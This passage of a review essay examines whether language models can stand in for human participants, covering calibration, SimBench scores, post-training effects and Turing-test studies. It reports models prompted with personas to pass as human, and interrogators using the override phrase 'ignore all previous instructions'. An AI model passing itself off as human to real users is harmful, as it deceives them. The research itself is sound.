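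Cui and colleagues offer the more favourable explanation that simulated data contain less noise and so reveal effects that the human studies were too small to detect. This may be true in some cases, since a null result does not prove there is no effect. But simulated answers also vary too little. Because a significance test compares the size of a difference with the spread of the answers, an artificially small spread makes even a trivial difference significant. The models' effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones, which extra precision would not explain.

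The models' success with the direction of effects is more convincing. If they had found an effect every time but guessed its direction, they would have matched only about half of the originals. Some of this success may come from memory, because the experiments were already in print, and some from materials that make the expected result obvious. The models also do worse on sensitive topics such as race and gender, for which Hullman and colleagues cite a fall in the replication rate from 77% to 42%.

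A better test for memory uses published findings that later turned out to be wrong. Wong and Maier are doing this in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* with Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on new participants. They use a silicon sample, a set of simulated participants whose personas mirror the make-up of a real population. In their pilot, the simulations agreed with the new human results in 55.6% of the studies whose original finding had held up, and in 14.3% of those whose finding had not. The models may have been repeating the published claims, or they may have been producing effects regardless of the study, as they did for Cui and colleagues. The number of studies is also tiny, since 14.3% is what one study out of seven would give.

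### Why one good match does not validate the next simulation

Researchers who want to use simulated participants on a new question usually begin by testing them on an old one. If the model's answers match people's, they treat the model as a substitute for people in related studies. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't rule out systematic error, however good the match.

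Part of their argument is that when a language model behaves as people do in a trust game, this is weaker evidence of how it handles trust in general than the same behaviour would be in a person. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one, so a teacher may reasonably infer the second ability from the first. Language models often pass one of these tests and fail the other.

The rest of the argument is statistical and draws on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues. For a simulation to replace human data safely, the model's training text must not include the scenarios the researcher wants to generalise to. Otherwise the test will overstate the model's accuracy on scenarios it has not seen. Researchers can check for this overlap only if the developer has documented the training data, or if the study is newer than the model. The large commercial models, which tend to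 match people best, usually come without such documentation.

The model's errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which is a stricter requirement than high accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a charity wants to know whether town and country residents give different amounts, and that both groups actually give $20 on average. A model predicts $22 for town residents and $18 for country residents. If the groups are equally large, these errors cancel out, and the model would pass a test on the overall mean. But its predictions would show a $4 difference that does not exist, and simulating more people would only make that difference look more certain. The charity could rule out this error only by learning how both groups actually behave, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

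### Correcting the model with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, the kind of correction that van Loon and Kanopka study. It works for differences between groups as well as for a single percentage. The charity could proceed as follows:

1. Ask 100 randomly chosen residents of each kind how much they would give.
2. Have the model predict the gifts of those same people.
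3. Subtract the real average from the predicted one in each group to find the model's error.
4. Have the model predict the gifts of 10,000 other residents, and subtract the error from each group's average.

| | Town | Country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gifts of the people asked | $20.50 | $19.80 | $0.70 |
| Model's predictions for those people | $22.60 | $18.10 | $4.50 |
| Model's error | +$2.10 | −$1.70 | $3.80 |
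| Model's predictions for the 10,000 others | $22.00 | $18.00 | $4.00 |
| Corrected estimate | $19.90 | $19.70 | $0.20 |

The correction removes nearly all of the false difference. In this example it also improves on the human answers alone, which showed a gap of $0.70. The model predicted larger gifts from the sampled town residents than from town residents in general, which suggests that the sample happened to include some generous people, and the method adjusts for that.

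If the model predicts individuals badly, such adjustments add noise. Prediction-powered inference, one form of calibration, therefore gives them a weight, λ:

corrected average = H − λ (M₁ − M₂)

H is the average human answer, M₁ is the model's average prediction for the same people, and M₂ is its average prediction for the large sample. With λ = 1, the formula gives the figures in the table, and with λ = 0, the model's predictions drop out. Researchers choose the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise.

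The gain depends on the correlation, r, between the model's predictions and people's answers. For a simple average and a very large simulated sample, adding the predictions makes n human answers as precise as n/(1 − r²) human answers alone. At r = 0.7, 100 people give the precision of about 196, but at r = 0.35 they give that of only 114. Gains in practice have been close to the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another team gained up to 14% on two social surveys. Better models may raise these figures, but people often answer the same question differently at different times, which limits how well anything can predict their answers.

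Calibration requires a human sample that represents the population the model is simulating, or that researchers have reweighted to match it. Researchers cannot simply use a sample of students to correct predictions about pensioners, for example. The sample must also be large enough to measure the model's error reliably, and Hullman and colleagues admit that a researcher with that many human answers might be just as happy using them alone.

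### Results that the model cannot have read

Defenders of simulation can reply that memory does not explain every success. An out-of-sample test compares a model's predictions with human results that were not in its training data. GPT-4 still predicted effects well for the experiments in Hewitt and colleagues' archive that were unpublished when its training ended. Elections allow a similar test, since no model could have access to the results of the 2026 Senate races before the vote.

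Such tests rule out recall of the particular result, but similar studies in the training data may still help the model. A model trained on reports of dozens of experiments on political messages may predict the next one well but be unable to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar game. These tests are also rare. Of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only Hewitt and colleagues' compared a model's predictions with human forecasts on new experiments.

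Manning and Horton give a stronger reply, because they tested transfer in the same game that Gao and colleagues had used as evidence against the models. They wrote ten prompts, most of which described different levels of strategic reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They then chose the mixture that best fitted the students' choices in the basic 11–20 game. Without further adjustment, the same mixture reduced prediction error by 84% in the costless version and 71% in the cycle version, compared with GPT-4o without instructions. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types, which have no clear connection to strategic reasoning, did not help.

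They next defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the instructed players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the game-theoretic equilibrium did. This implies that uninstructed GPT-4o predicted people slightly worse than equilibrium theory, which economists consider a poor guide to how people play a game for the first time.

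Gao and colleagues' warning therefore holds for an off-the-shelf model, but their broader claim that success on one task never guarantees success on a similar one is too strong if it means that researchers cannot establish transfer at all. Because Manning and Horton drew the games at random, their estimate of average accuracy applies to the whole family of games, even if GPT-4o had memorised a few of them. The estimate does not guarantee a good prediction for any particular game, and it does not cover games outside the family. To get similar assurance about dictator games or opinion surveys, researchers would have to define a new family of tasks and collect new human answers.

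## The case that it depends on the task

Gao and colleagues studied one game, and Manning and Horton one family of games. Their results are hard to compare with those of an opinion survey because each team chooses its own models, prompts and measures. Hu and colleagues built SimBench to score many kinds of task on one scale. They collected 20 sets of human answers, including national opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes, from people in more than 130 countries. They then tested 45 language models. The same models came fairly close to people on some datasets and did worse than guesswork on others, which suggests that human-likeness does not depend on the model alone.

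For each question, the model receives a short description of a group, such as "You are an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker from the United States", and predicts what share of the group chose each answer. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and the other has 6,343 test cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

### How SimBench scores a prediction

The score compares the model with someone who knows nothing and spreads the answers evenly over the options:

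S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the human response distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U is the even spread. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction only as good as the even spread scores 0. A negative score means the prediction was further from the human distribution than the even spread was.

If 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, an even split between yes and no is at a total variation distance of 0.20 from their answers. A model that predicts either 58% or 82% yes is at a distance of 0.12 and scores 40. A model that predicts 100% yes picks the more popular answer, but it is at a distance of 0.30 and scores −50.

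The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was about two-fifths smaller than the even spread's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Most of the 45 models scored under 20, and ten scored below 0. In the example, the prediction of 82% scores 40 but is much closer to the human 70% than to an even 50%. So Hu and colleagues cannot infer from the top score, as they do, that even the best model's predictions are closer to the even spread than to people's answers.

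When people split evenly on a question, the even spread matches them exactly, so dividing by its distance from their answers would mean dividing by zero. Hu and colleagues instead divide by its average distance across the whole dataset. The even spread can therefore score well above 0 on a question where people are divided, and below 0 on one where they agree.

### Opinions, choices and unpopular beliefs

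The leading models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes, such as Afrobarometer, which covers 39 African countries, and OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions on which the best scores were around 60. They did worse on Choices13k, where people choose between two gambles, and on the Moral Machine, where people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Even these models often scored below 0 on three other datasets, which cover Machiavellianism (the belief that manipulating other people is justified if it works), conspiracy theories, and how funny people find jokes.

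Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training causes these failures. Developers train models not to endorse manipulation or conspiracy theories, which may also make the models worse at predicting how many people do endorse them. At least one result doesn't fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, though the questionnaire has only 22 questions. It is also less clear why this training would stop a model from predicting which jokes people like.

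The difference between opinions and choices depends partly on how predictions are scored. SimBench scores a model by how much its prediction improves on an even spread across the answers, so a model can be close to people and still score poorly if the even spread is close too. Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on the raw distances between predictions and people's answers, allowing for differences between models and for how divided people were. Predictions were 0.097 closer to people on the gambles than on Afrobarometer, and 0.044 closer on the Moral Machine. The gambles were almost level with the American opinion questions, which were 0.108 closer than Afrobarometer. Predictions about jokes were still poor, at 0.110 further from people than those on Afrobarometer. The regression includes weak models, so the order may differ for the best ones. But it suggests that models are not especially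 far from people on choices, even though they improve less on the even spread there.

The gambles also average only 17 responses per question. If half of a population preferred each gamble, a sample of 17 would typically miss the true share by about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect model would appear to make errors. The Moral Machine questions average 4,601 responses, so sampling error can't explain the low scores there.

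### Stated values and actual choices

Hu and colleagues call the difference between opinions and choices a "value-action gap", an idea they take from work by Hua Shen and colleagues on whether models act in line with the values they state. Economists make a similar distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives when asked general questions with its decisions in concrete situations. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites further work that found substantial differences between models' stated and revealed preferences.

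SimBench compares a model's predictions of people's opinions with its predictions of people's choices, on unrelated questions and from different samples of people. It does not check whether the model's own choices match its own values. *Alignment Revisited* points out that people's choices also often depart from their stated preferences. A faithful simulation of people should therefore reproduce that difference.

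The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices in concrete situations also depends on how researchers ask. Most studies force the model to choose between two options, even if it has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could stay neutral while stating their values, the values they did state agreed much better with their forced choices in the situations. When models could stay neutral in the situations, many nearly always did, and agreement fell to about zero or below.

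A better test of Hu and colleagues' distinction would compare attitudes and behaviour on the same subject. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) does this with 12 models and 30 tests about online security and privacy. The highest score by any model was 78.6 on attitudes and 67.1 on behaviour. This supports the distinction, unless the behaviour tests were simply harder.

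### What post-training does to the variety of answers

Hu and colleagues' most important result comes from grouping the questions in the same 20 datasets by how much people disagree on them. They measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by the highest value possible for that number of options, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For each of 13 base models, they subtracted its score from that of its instruction-tuned version, then averaged the differences across questions with similar entropy.

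Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, and became a loss above a normalized entropy of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%, so tuning tended to lower the score when the majority was smaller than about three to one. The correlation between entropy and the gain was −0.94, but it was computed on averages. Individual questions are much less predictable, and the regression on raw distances explains only 17% of their variation.

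Hu and colleagues base their explanation on what each kind of training rewards. Pre-training, which produces the base model, penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something people write. If 60% of writers continue a sentence one way and 40% another, a model that puts 99% on the first continuation is penalised heavily whenever the second one appears. It does better to cover both, so theorists call this objective mass-covering. In learning from human feedback, the target gives more weight to answers that raters prefer. The model is penalised mainly for producing answers with little weight in the target, and only slightly for leaving out an acceptable answer. Theorists call this objective mode-seeking, because the model can concentrate on one peak, or mode, of the target.

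Pre-training minimises Σ p log(p/q), where p is an answer's share in human text and q is the model's probability for it. Feedback training minimises Σ q log(q/σ), where σ is the answer's share in the target. If the target is a 60–40 split and the model puts 99% on the first answer, the penalty is 1.70 bits under the first formula and 0.66 bits under the second.

However, both penalties reach zero only when the model matches its target exactly, so a flexible model would keep a 60–40 split if the target had one. Much of the narrowing probably comes from the target. In the theory Hu and colleagues cite, the target multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. If that factor is nine times as large for the first answer as for the second, a 60–40 split in the base model becomes 93–7 in the target.

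Scores for OLMo 2, a family of open models, don't fit the explanation neatly either. Its developers released a version after each stage of training, and Hu and colleagues tested these versions at three model sizes.

| Stage of training | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After training on example responses | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After training on preferences between responses | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
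| Final version | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

Training on example responses lowered the score at every model size, even though it uses the same mass-covering objective as pre-training. Preference training, which introduces the mode-seeking objective, raised the scores of the two larger models. Overall scores combine gains on some questions with losses on others, so we can't tell from them which stage narrowed the answers. But Ziaei measured the spread of answers directly in another family of models and also found a large drop in the first stage of post-training.

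### Separating the gain from the loss

Tuned models lead the SimBench ranking even though tuning hurts performance on questions that divide people. To explain this, Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the part of tuning's average effect that passes through the entropy of the model's predictions from the part that doesn't.

1. Tuning lowered the normalized entropy of the predictions by 0.11.
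2. Among models of the same family answering similar questions, a full unit of entropy went with a score 15.6 points higher.
3. Multiplying the two gives a loss through narrower answers, which comes to 1.74 points before rounding.
4. The remaining effect of tuning was a gain of 6.46 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to better instruction-following.

The net effect is a gain of 4.72 points. But the analysis does not isolate the effect of training, because Hu and colleagues questioned the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they used the probability that the model gave to each answer's letter. They asked tuned models to write down what percentage of the group would choose each answer. This difference is close to the one Grief-Albert and colleagues draw between emulation and estimation. When Hu and colleagues used answer probabilities for the tuned models too, they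 all did worse, and many scored far below 0. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from the change in method. If a researcher has a tuned model answer as one participant at a time, the loss from narrower answers is probably larger than 1.74 points.

The base models' advantage on divided questions is also open to doubt. An even spread across the answer options matches people's answers more closely as those answers become more divided, so a model with uninformative predictions would show the same advantage. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2 overall, barely better than the even spread. A base model may preserve the variety of human answers, or its predictions may just be uninformative, and the relation with entropy alone isn't enough to tell which.

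### Evidence that tuning does more than narrow the answers

A larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results for tuning. It expanded the dataset behind Centaur to 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model assigned to each person's actual responses. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and they did better on average in every type of experiment.

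The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they are growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

This appears to contradict SimBench, where the best models are all tuned. Much of the conflict may come from the measurement method. Binz and colleagues used answer probabilities for every model, and tuned models also did badly on SimBench when Hu and colleagues measured them that way. Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3 also showed that the method can affect which version does better.

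Binz and colleagues also tested whether narrower answers explain the whole effect. If tuning only narrowed a model's answers, its most probable answer would stay the same and would match people's choices as often as before. The tuned models' most probable answers matched less often, so tuning must also change which answer is most probable. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, which a base model may pick up from text and which developers then replace with correct reasoning.

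Tuning makes models worse at predicting people on only some kinds of choice. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reports that base models predicted people better than tuned models in games of several rounds, by a ratio of nearly ten to one, but tuned models did better on one-shot games and lotteries. The number of rounds seems to matter more here than whether the task involves an opinion or a choice.

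Further training on human answers can restore some of the lost variety. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (November 2026) reported a preregistered test on 22 survey questions, on subjects such as public transport and vacant lots. An unmodified model ranked the questions' average answers fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but the variance of its answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 among people. Fine-tuning on survey data from 2024 or 2025 raised the variance to 0.09 but did not improve the ranking of the averages. Even with the variance closer to people's, the full distributions of answers still differed significantly from theirs on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

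### Centaur against ordinary tuning

On SimBench, a base Llama model scored 1.2 and its instruction-tuned version scored 16.6. Centaur, a version of the same model trained on individual people's choices, scored 8.5. Instruction tuning helped most where people agreed, while Centaur, like the base model, did better as people became more divided. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two methods have complementary strengths and that combining them might produce a better simulator.

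The order was reversed at a smaller size: Minitaur, a version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.5, while the instruction-tuned Llama of that size scored −0.2. Minitaur also beat the much larger Centaur, which is hard to explain if training on human choices mainly builds on the abilities of the base model. The comparisons with instruction-tuned models also don't separate the effect of training from that of the method, because Hu and colleagues classed Centaur and Minitaur as base models and used their answer probabilities.

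SimBench's 20 datasets are not all new to Centaur, although Hu and colleagues consider the benchmark a test on unfamiliar data. The gambles come from an experiment that *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) lists as part of Centaur's training data. An overlap would have helped Centaur, so it cannot explain the lower score. On experiments outside its training set in Binz and colleagues' newer dataset, Centaur improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Post-training can therefore make a model more human-like when developers train it on human behaviour.

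### Larger models and better-informed models

Larger models generally scored higher on SimBench. Among the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models, the score rose from −0.2 with 8 billion parameters to 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion, or about five points for each doubling in size. At that rate, it would take about 14 more doublings to reach 100. But Google's Gemma 3 did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion, and the base version of Llama 3.1 scored lower with 70 billion than with 8 billion.

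Ziems and colleagues studied the effect of scale more closely, using only base models. They compared 85 small models trained with different amounts of computing power, then 35 larger open models. More computing power improved predictions on opinion surveys, psychology experiments and a study that followed Americans over several decades, but the rate of improvement varied greatly. On the long-running study, the best model correctly predicted 65% of people's latest answers, and the researchers estimate that five more percentage points would require over 1,000 times as much computing power.

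Scale seemed unlikely to improve results much in about a third of the psychology experiments, and the broad type of task did not explain which ones. Some of the best results came from experiments in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards, like slot machines. But when the rewards were related, so that a person could learn about one option from another, scale made no difference. It also helped little in some studies of risk aversion, where the same person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem in most of the five hardest cases. It did help with an experiment on people's patience for delayed rewards, and Ziems and colleagues infer that the models had lacked data on the right population in that case.

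In opinion surveys, the link between a model's general ability and its accuracy depended heavily on the population. Scores on standard benchmarks explained 60% of the differences between models in predicting Canadians' answers, but only 6% in predicting Pakistanis' answers. The link was stronger for places whose cities appear more often in a sample of training text (a rank correlation of 0.8). This partly supports the sceptics' argument about memory, because models predict best for populations that appear often in their training text, even if they have not memorised the survey's results.

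Hu and colleagues also found that knowledge matters. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. Eight models are too few for these figures to be precise, but Ziems and colleagues also found that knowledge was a stronger predictor than programming or multi-step reasoning.

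A model that does well on one set of tasks may not do well on another. In the security and privacy tests, smaller models often beat larger ones, and newer models were only slightly better than older ones. GPT-4.1 ranked third on SimBench but last of the 12 models in these tests. Only 13 points separated the best and worst models, though, so the ranking may mean little.

### Extra reasoning

Reasoning before answering has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming, but it did not help on SimBench.

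| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes the models too rational, while people often answer from habit or rules of thumb. Newer models give similar results. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 could predict where people click first on a web page. Its agreement with the human ranking was 0.30 with reasoning and 0.27 in the baseline without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent benefit from reasoning when Qwen3 models of several sizes simulated users from long records of behaviour. The models' written reasoning often consisted of generic justifications and shallow guesses.

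*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) tested whether knowing people's reasons improves predictions of what they intend to buy. People's own reasons worked best, while reasons invented by a language model often made the predictions worse. For example, one person counted a product's natural ingredients against it because they doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect well enough. A simulated customer might count the same ingredients in the product's favour because the product description presents them as a benefit.

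The evidence is different when people also have to reason through the task. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared models' judgments of unfamiliar games with people's. Ordinary models' judgments were closer to people's when the models reasoned step by step, and reasoning models' judgments were closer still. But the similarity was limited, since it was hard to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice convincingly. Reasoning seems to help when it resembles how people reach their answers, until the model becomes better at the task than they are.

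### Predicting particular groups

On SimBench, models predicted the answers of particular groups less accurately than those of the general population on the same questions. Among the five models tested, the average drop ranged from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.6 for the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points), followed by political affiliation or ideology (5.0) and religious denomination (4.8). Age (1.5) and gender (1.2) made little difference.

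Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the losses on ordinary survey questions are probably smaller. A model that ignored the description and gave the same prediction for every group would also lose points on these questions, so the scores do not show whether the models exaggerate the differences between groups or mostly overlook them. The scores also cover only one trait at a time. Combining traits, as in a description of older rural women, would have left too few people for reliable percentages.

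### What the benchmark leaves out

SimBench contains only multiple-choice questions that a model answers in a single turn. Hu and colleagues used English wording for every question, including those from surveys that people answered in other languages. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the top score of 40.8 does not show what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

The models' training data may also have included some of the results. Hu and colleagues argue that this had little effect, because most of the data sit in specialised files that a model would not process as ordinary text, and because scores of around 60 on the best-known American surveys are far from perfect. But published survey reports often state the percentages in plain text. Partial memorisation could raise a score without bringing it near 100, and it would help most on well-known opinion surveys, where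 the models did best.

Newer benchmarks cover longer and more varied behaviour. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) gives models long records of what real users did in several settings and asks them to predict what the users did next. Human judges with the same records did substantially better than the models, although they too had trouble finding the relevant details in them. *OdysSim* (2026) tested models such as GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 23 simulation tasks. It reports that the proprietary models scored about 21 to 27 on Human-Chat and about 74 to 78 on Socsci210. The tasks come from different benchmarks, so unlike SimBench's scores, these do not rank the tasks on a common scale.

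## Whether passing as human in conversation shows human-like behaviour

SimBench leaves out conversation, where language models have had their best-known success at passing for people. Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his first version, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

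Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The organisers of at least one contest used these figures as a pass mark, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the figures were part of his forecast, not the test.

### The three-party test

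In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the machine version of the game. An interrogator chats with two "witnesses" side by side on a split screen, one a person and the other a machine, and then decides which is the person. The model's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the person. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%, so Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators do no better than chance.

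The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which lasted up to five minutes and typically had eight messages. The software delayed the models' replies according to the length of the messages, so that interrogators would not identify the models by their speed.

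Jones and Bergen told each language model in its prompt that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also described the game and included recent news. A longer version added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they included GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

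| Model's win rate | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
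| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in nearly three games out of four when it had the persona, but without it the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA. When the models had no persona, the students reliably identified both as machines, while on Prolific the models' lower win rates could have been due to chance.

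Five minutes is short for two conversations at once, so Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 people from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. It won 89 of 150 games, or 59.3%, which is only just significantly above half. LLaMa won 56%, and its average for the shorter games hides a drop because it included the students. Among Prolific participants alone, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that more time helps interrogators a little.

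### A test that the model failed

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They brought people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand into a laboratory and let the interrogators take as long as they wanted. Of 37 interrogators, 36 correctly identified the model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They also ran Turing's original game 37 times with other participants, and only 16 interrogators could tell the man from the woman. By Turing's standard, the machine should have fooled interrogators about as often as the men did, but it fooled 3% of them while the men fooled 57%. The choice of standard does not explain the disagreement with Jones and Bergen, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the persona would also have met Turing's.

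Temtsin and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Their games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as those in Jones and Bergen's second set, and the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The interrogator was right in all four games that ended within five minutes, although interrogators who stopped early had probably found the task easy.

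GPT-4-Turbo is also an older model than GPT-4.5, which must account for part of the difference. But in Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4o won 21% of its games without any persona. If GPT-4-Turbo had the same chance of winning each game, the probability of it winning at most one of 37 would be less than 1 in 500. Even ELIZA won far more often than one game in 37, so something besides the model must have changed.

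The prompt is one possible explanation. Temtsin and his colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to act as a student at their university with a unisex name and to choose its other traits. They asked for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, in at most two sentences at a time, which is an odd mixture for a student chatting with a stranger. They also told it to pause before answering, as if thinking and typing, which a language model cannot do on its own. Jones and Bergen therefore used software to add the delay. Their prompts also included recent news and the current psychology courses, which a real student would know about. Removing the persona halved GPT-4.5's win rate, so a poor prompt could easily have a large effect.

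The interrogators also worked under different conditions. In New Zealand they sat in a supervised room, practised beforehand and played only one game each. Prolific participants could work from anywhere, and nobody checked whether they were paying attention. Expertise probably doesn't explain the difference, because Temtsin and his colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from the New Zealand games. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the prompt and the interrogators' conditions seem more likely than the time limit. Testing a newer model with Jones and Bergen's persona in the New Zealand laboratory would help settle the question.

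### Finnish, and a chat room of four

A study from Finland adds to the evidence against short time limits as the reason judges mistake models for people. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is less common in training data and whose everyday form differs markedly from the written one. They preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance. Each of 36 participants sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers at the same time. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

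With so few games, the true accuracy among judges who make up their minds could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The model also had some help from an instruction in the software to match the length of the human's answer. Still, the judges had plenty of time and fell far short of the near-perfect detection in New Zealand.

ChatGPT also wrote its own prompt, after the researchers described the experiment and asked for instructions that would make a model credible. It proposed the persona of a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short, sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendliness. Bergen had told UC San Diego that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work this out, at least when asked to plan in advance.

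Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, ran a group version of the Turing test with 17 people and 19 language-model agents. They put participants into chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked everyone, including the models, which of the others were human. The people's accuracy was 72.1% and the models' was 46.9%.

It is unclear what the 72.1% measures. According to the text, an answer is correct only if it names every human in the room and nobody else, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight. A figure caption describes labelling each participant separately, which fits the other results better. When people called someone human, they were right half the time, and they found 65.8% of the humans. If the figures refer to separate labels, calling every participant a machine would also have been right 72.1% of the time, because people's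 "human" labels were right as often as wrong. Those labels would still have been better than chance, since only about 28% of the participants they judged would have been human. The agents ran on small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

### What judges look for

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were about the witness's writing style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). Jones told UC San Diego that well-prompted models can show the same tone, directness, humour and fallibility as people.

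Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but these were not the strategies they used most. Asking about human experiences worked badly, perhaps because the models' training text contains so many descriptions of experiences like being in love. When interrogators judged correctly, they often relied on how the witness handled questions, or on the witness not knowing something that any AI would know.

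Mistakes and brevity are natural cues that a writer is human, because people in a hurry write short messages with errors. People in the Turing Hotel averaged 5.3 words per message, while the models wrote more than three times as many. People also made about twice as many spelling errors as the models. In *A moral Turing test*, participants tried to tell whether a person or a model had written a justification for a moral choice. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns all influenced their guesses, which were better than chance but less than 75% accurate.

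A prompt can make a model imitate such cues, which then mislead judges. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments. Two of these were correct, 15 were wrong and the rest were undecided. Most were wrong because ChatGPT had usually written the colloquial answer. Judges did better when they asked about personal memories and feelings, or probed the known limits of language models. Wrong expectations about AI helped even ELIZA, which some interrogators took for the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

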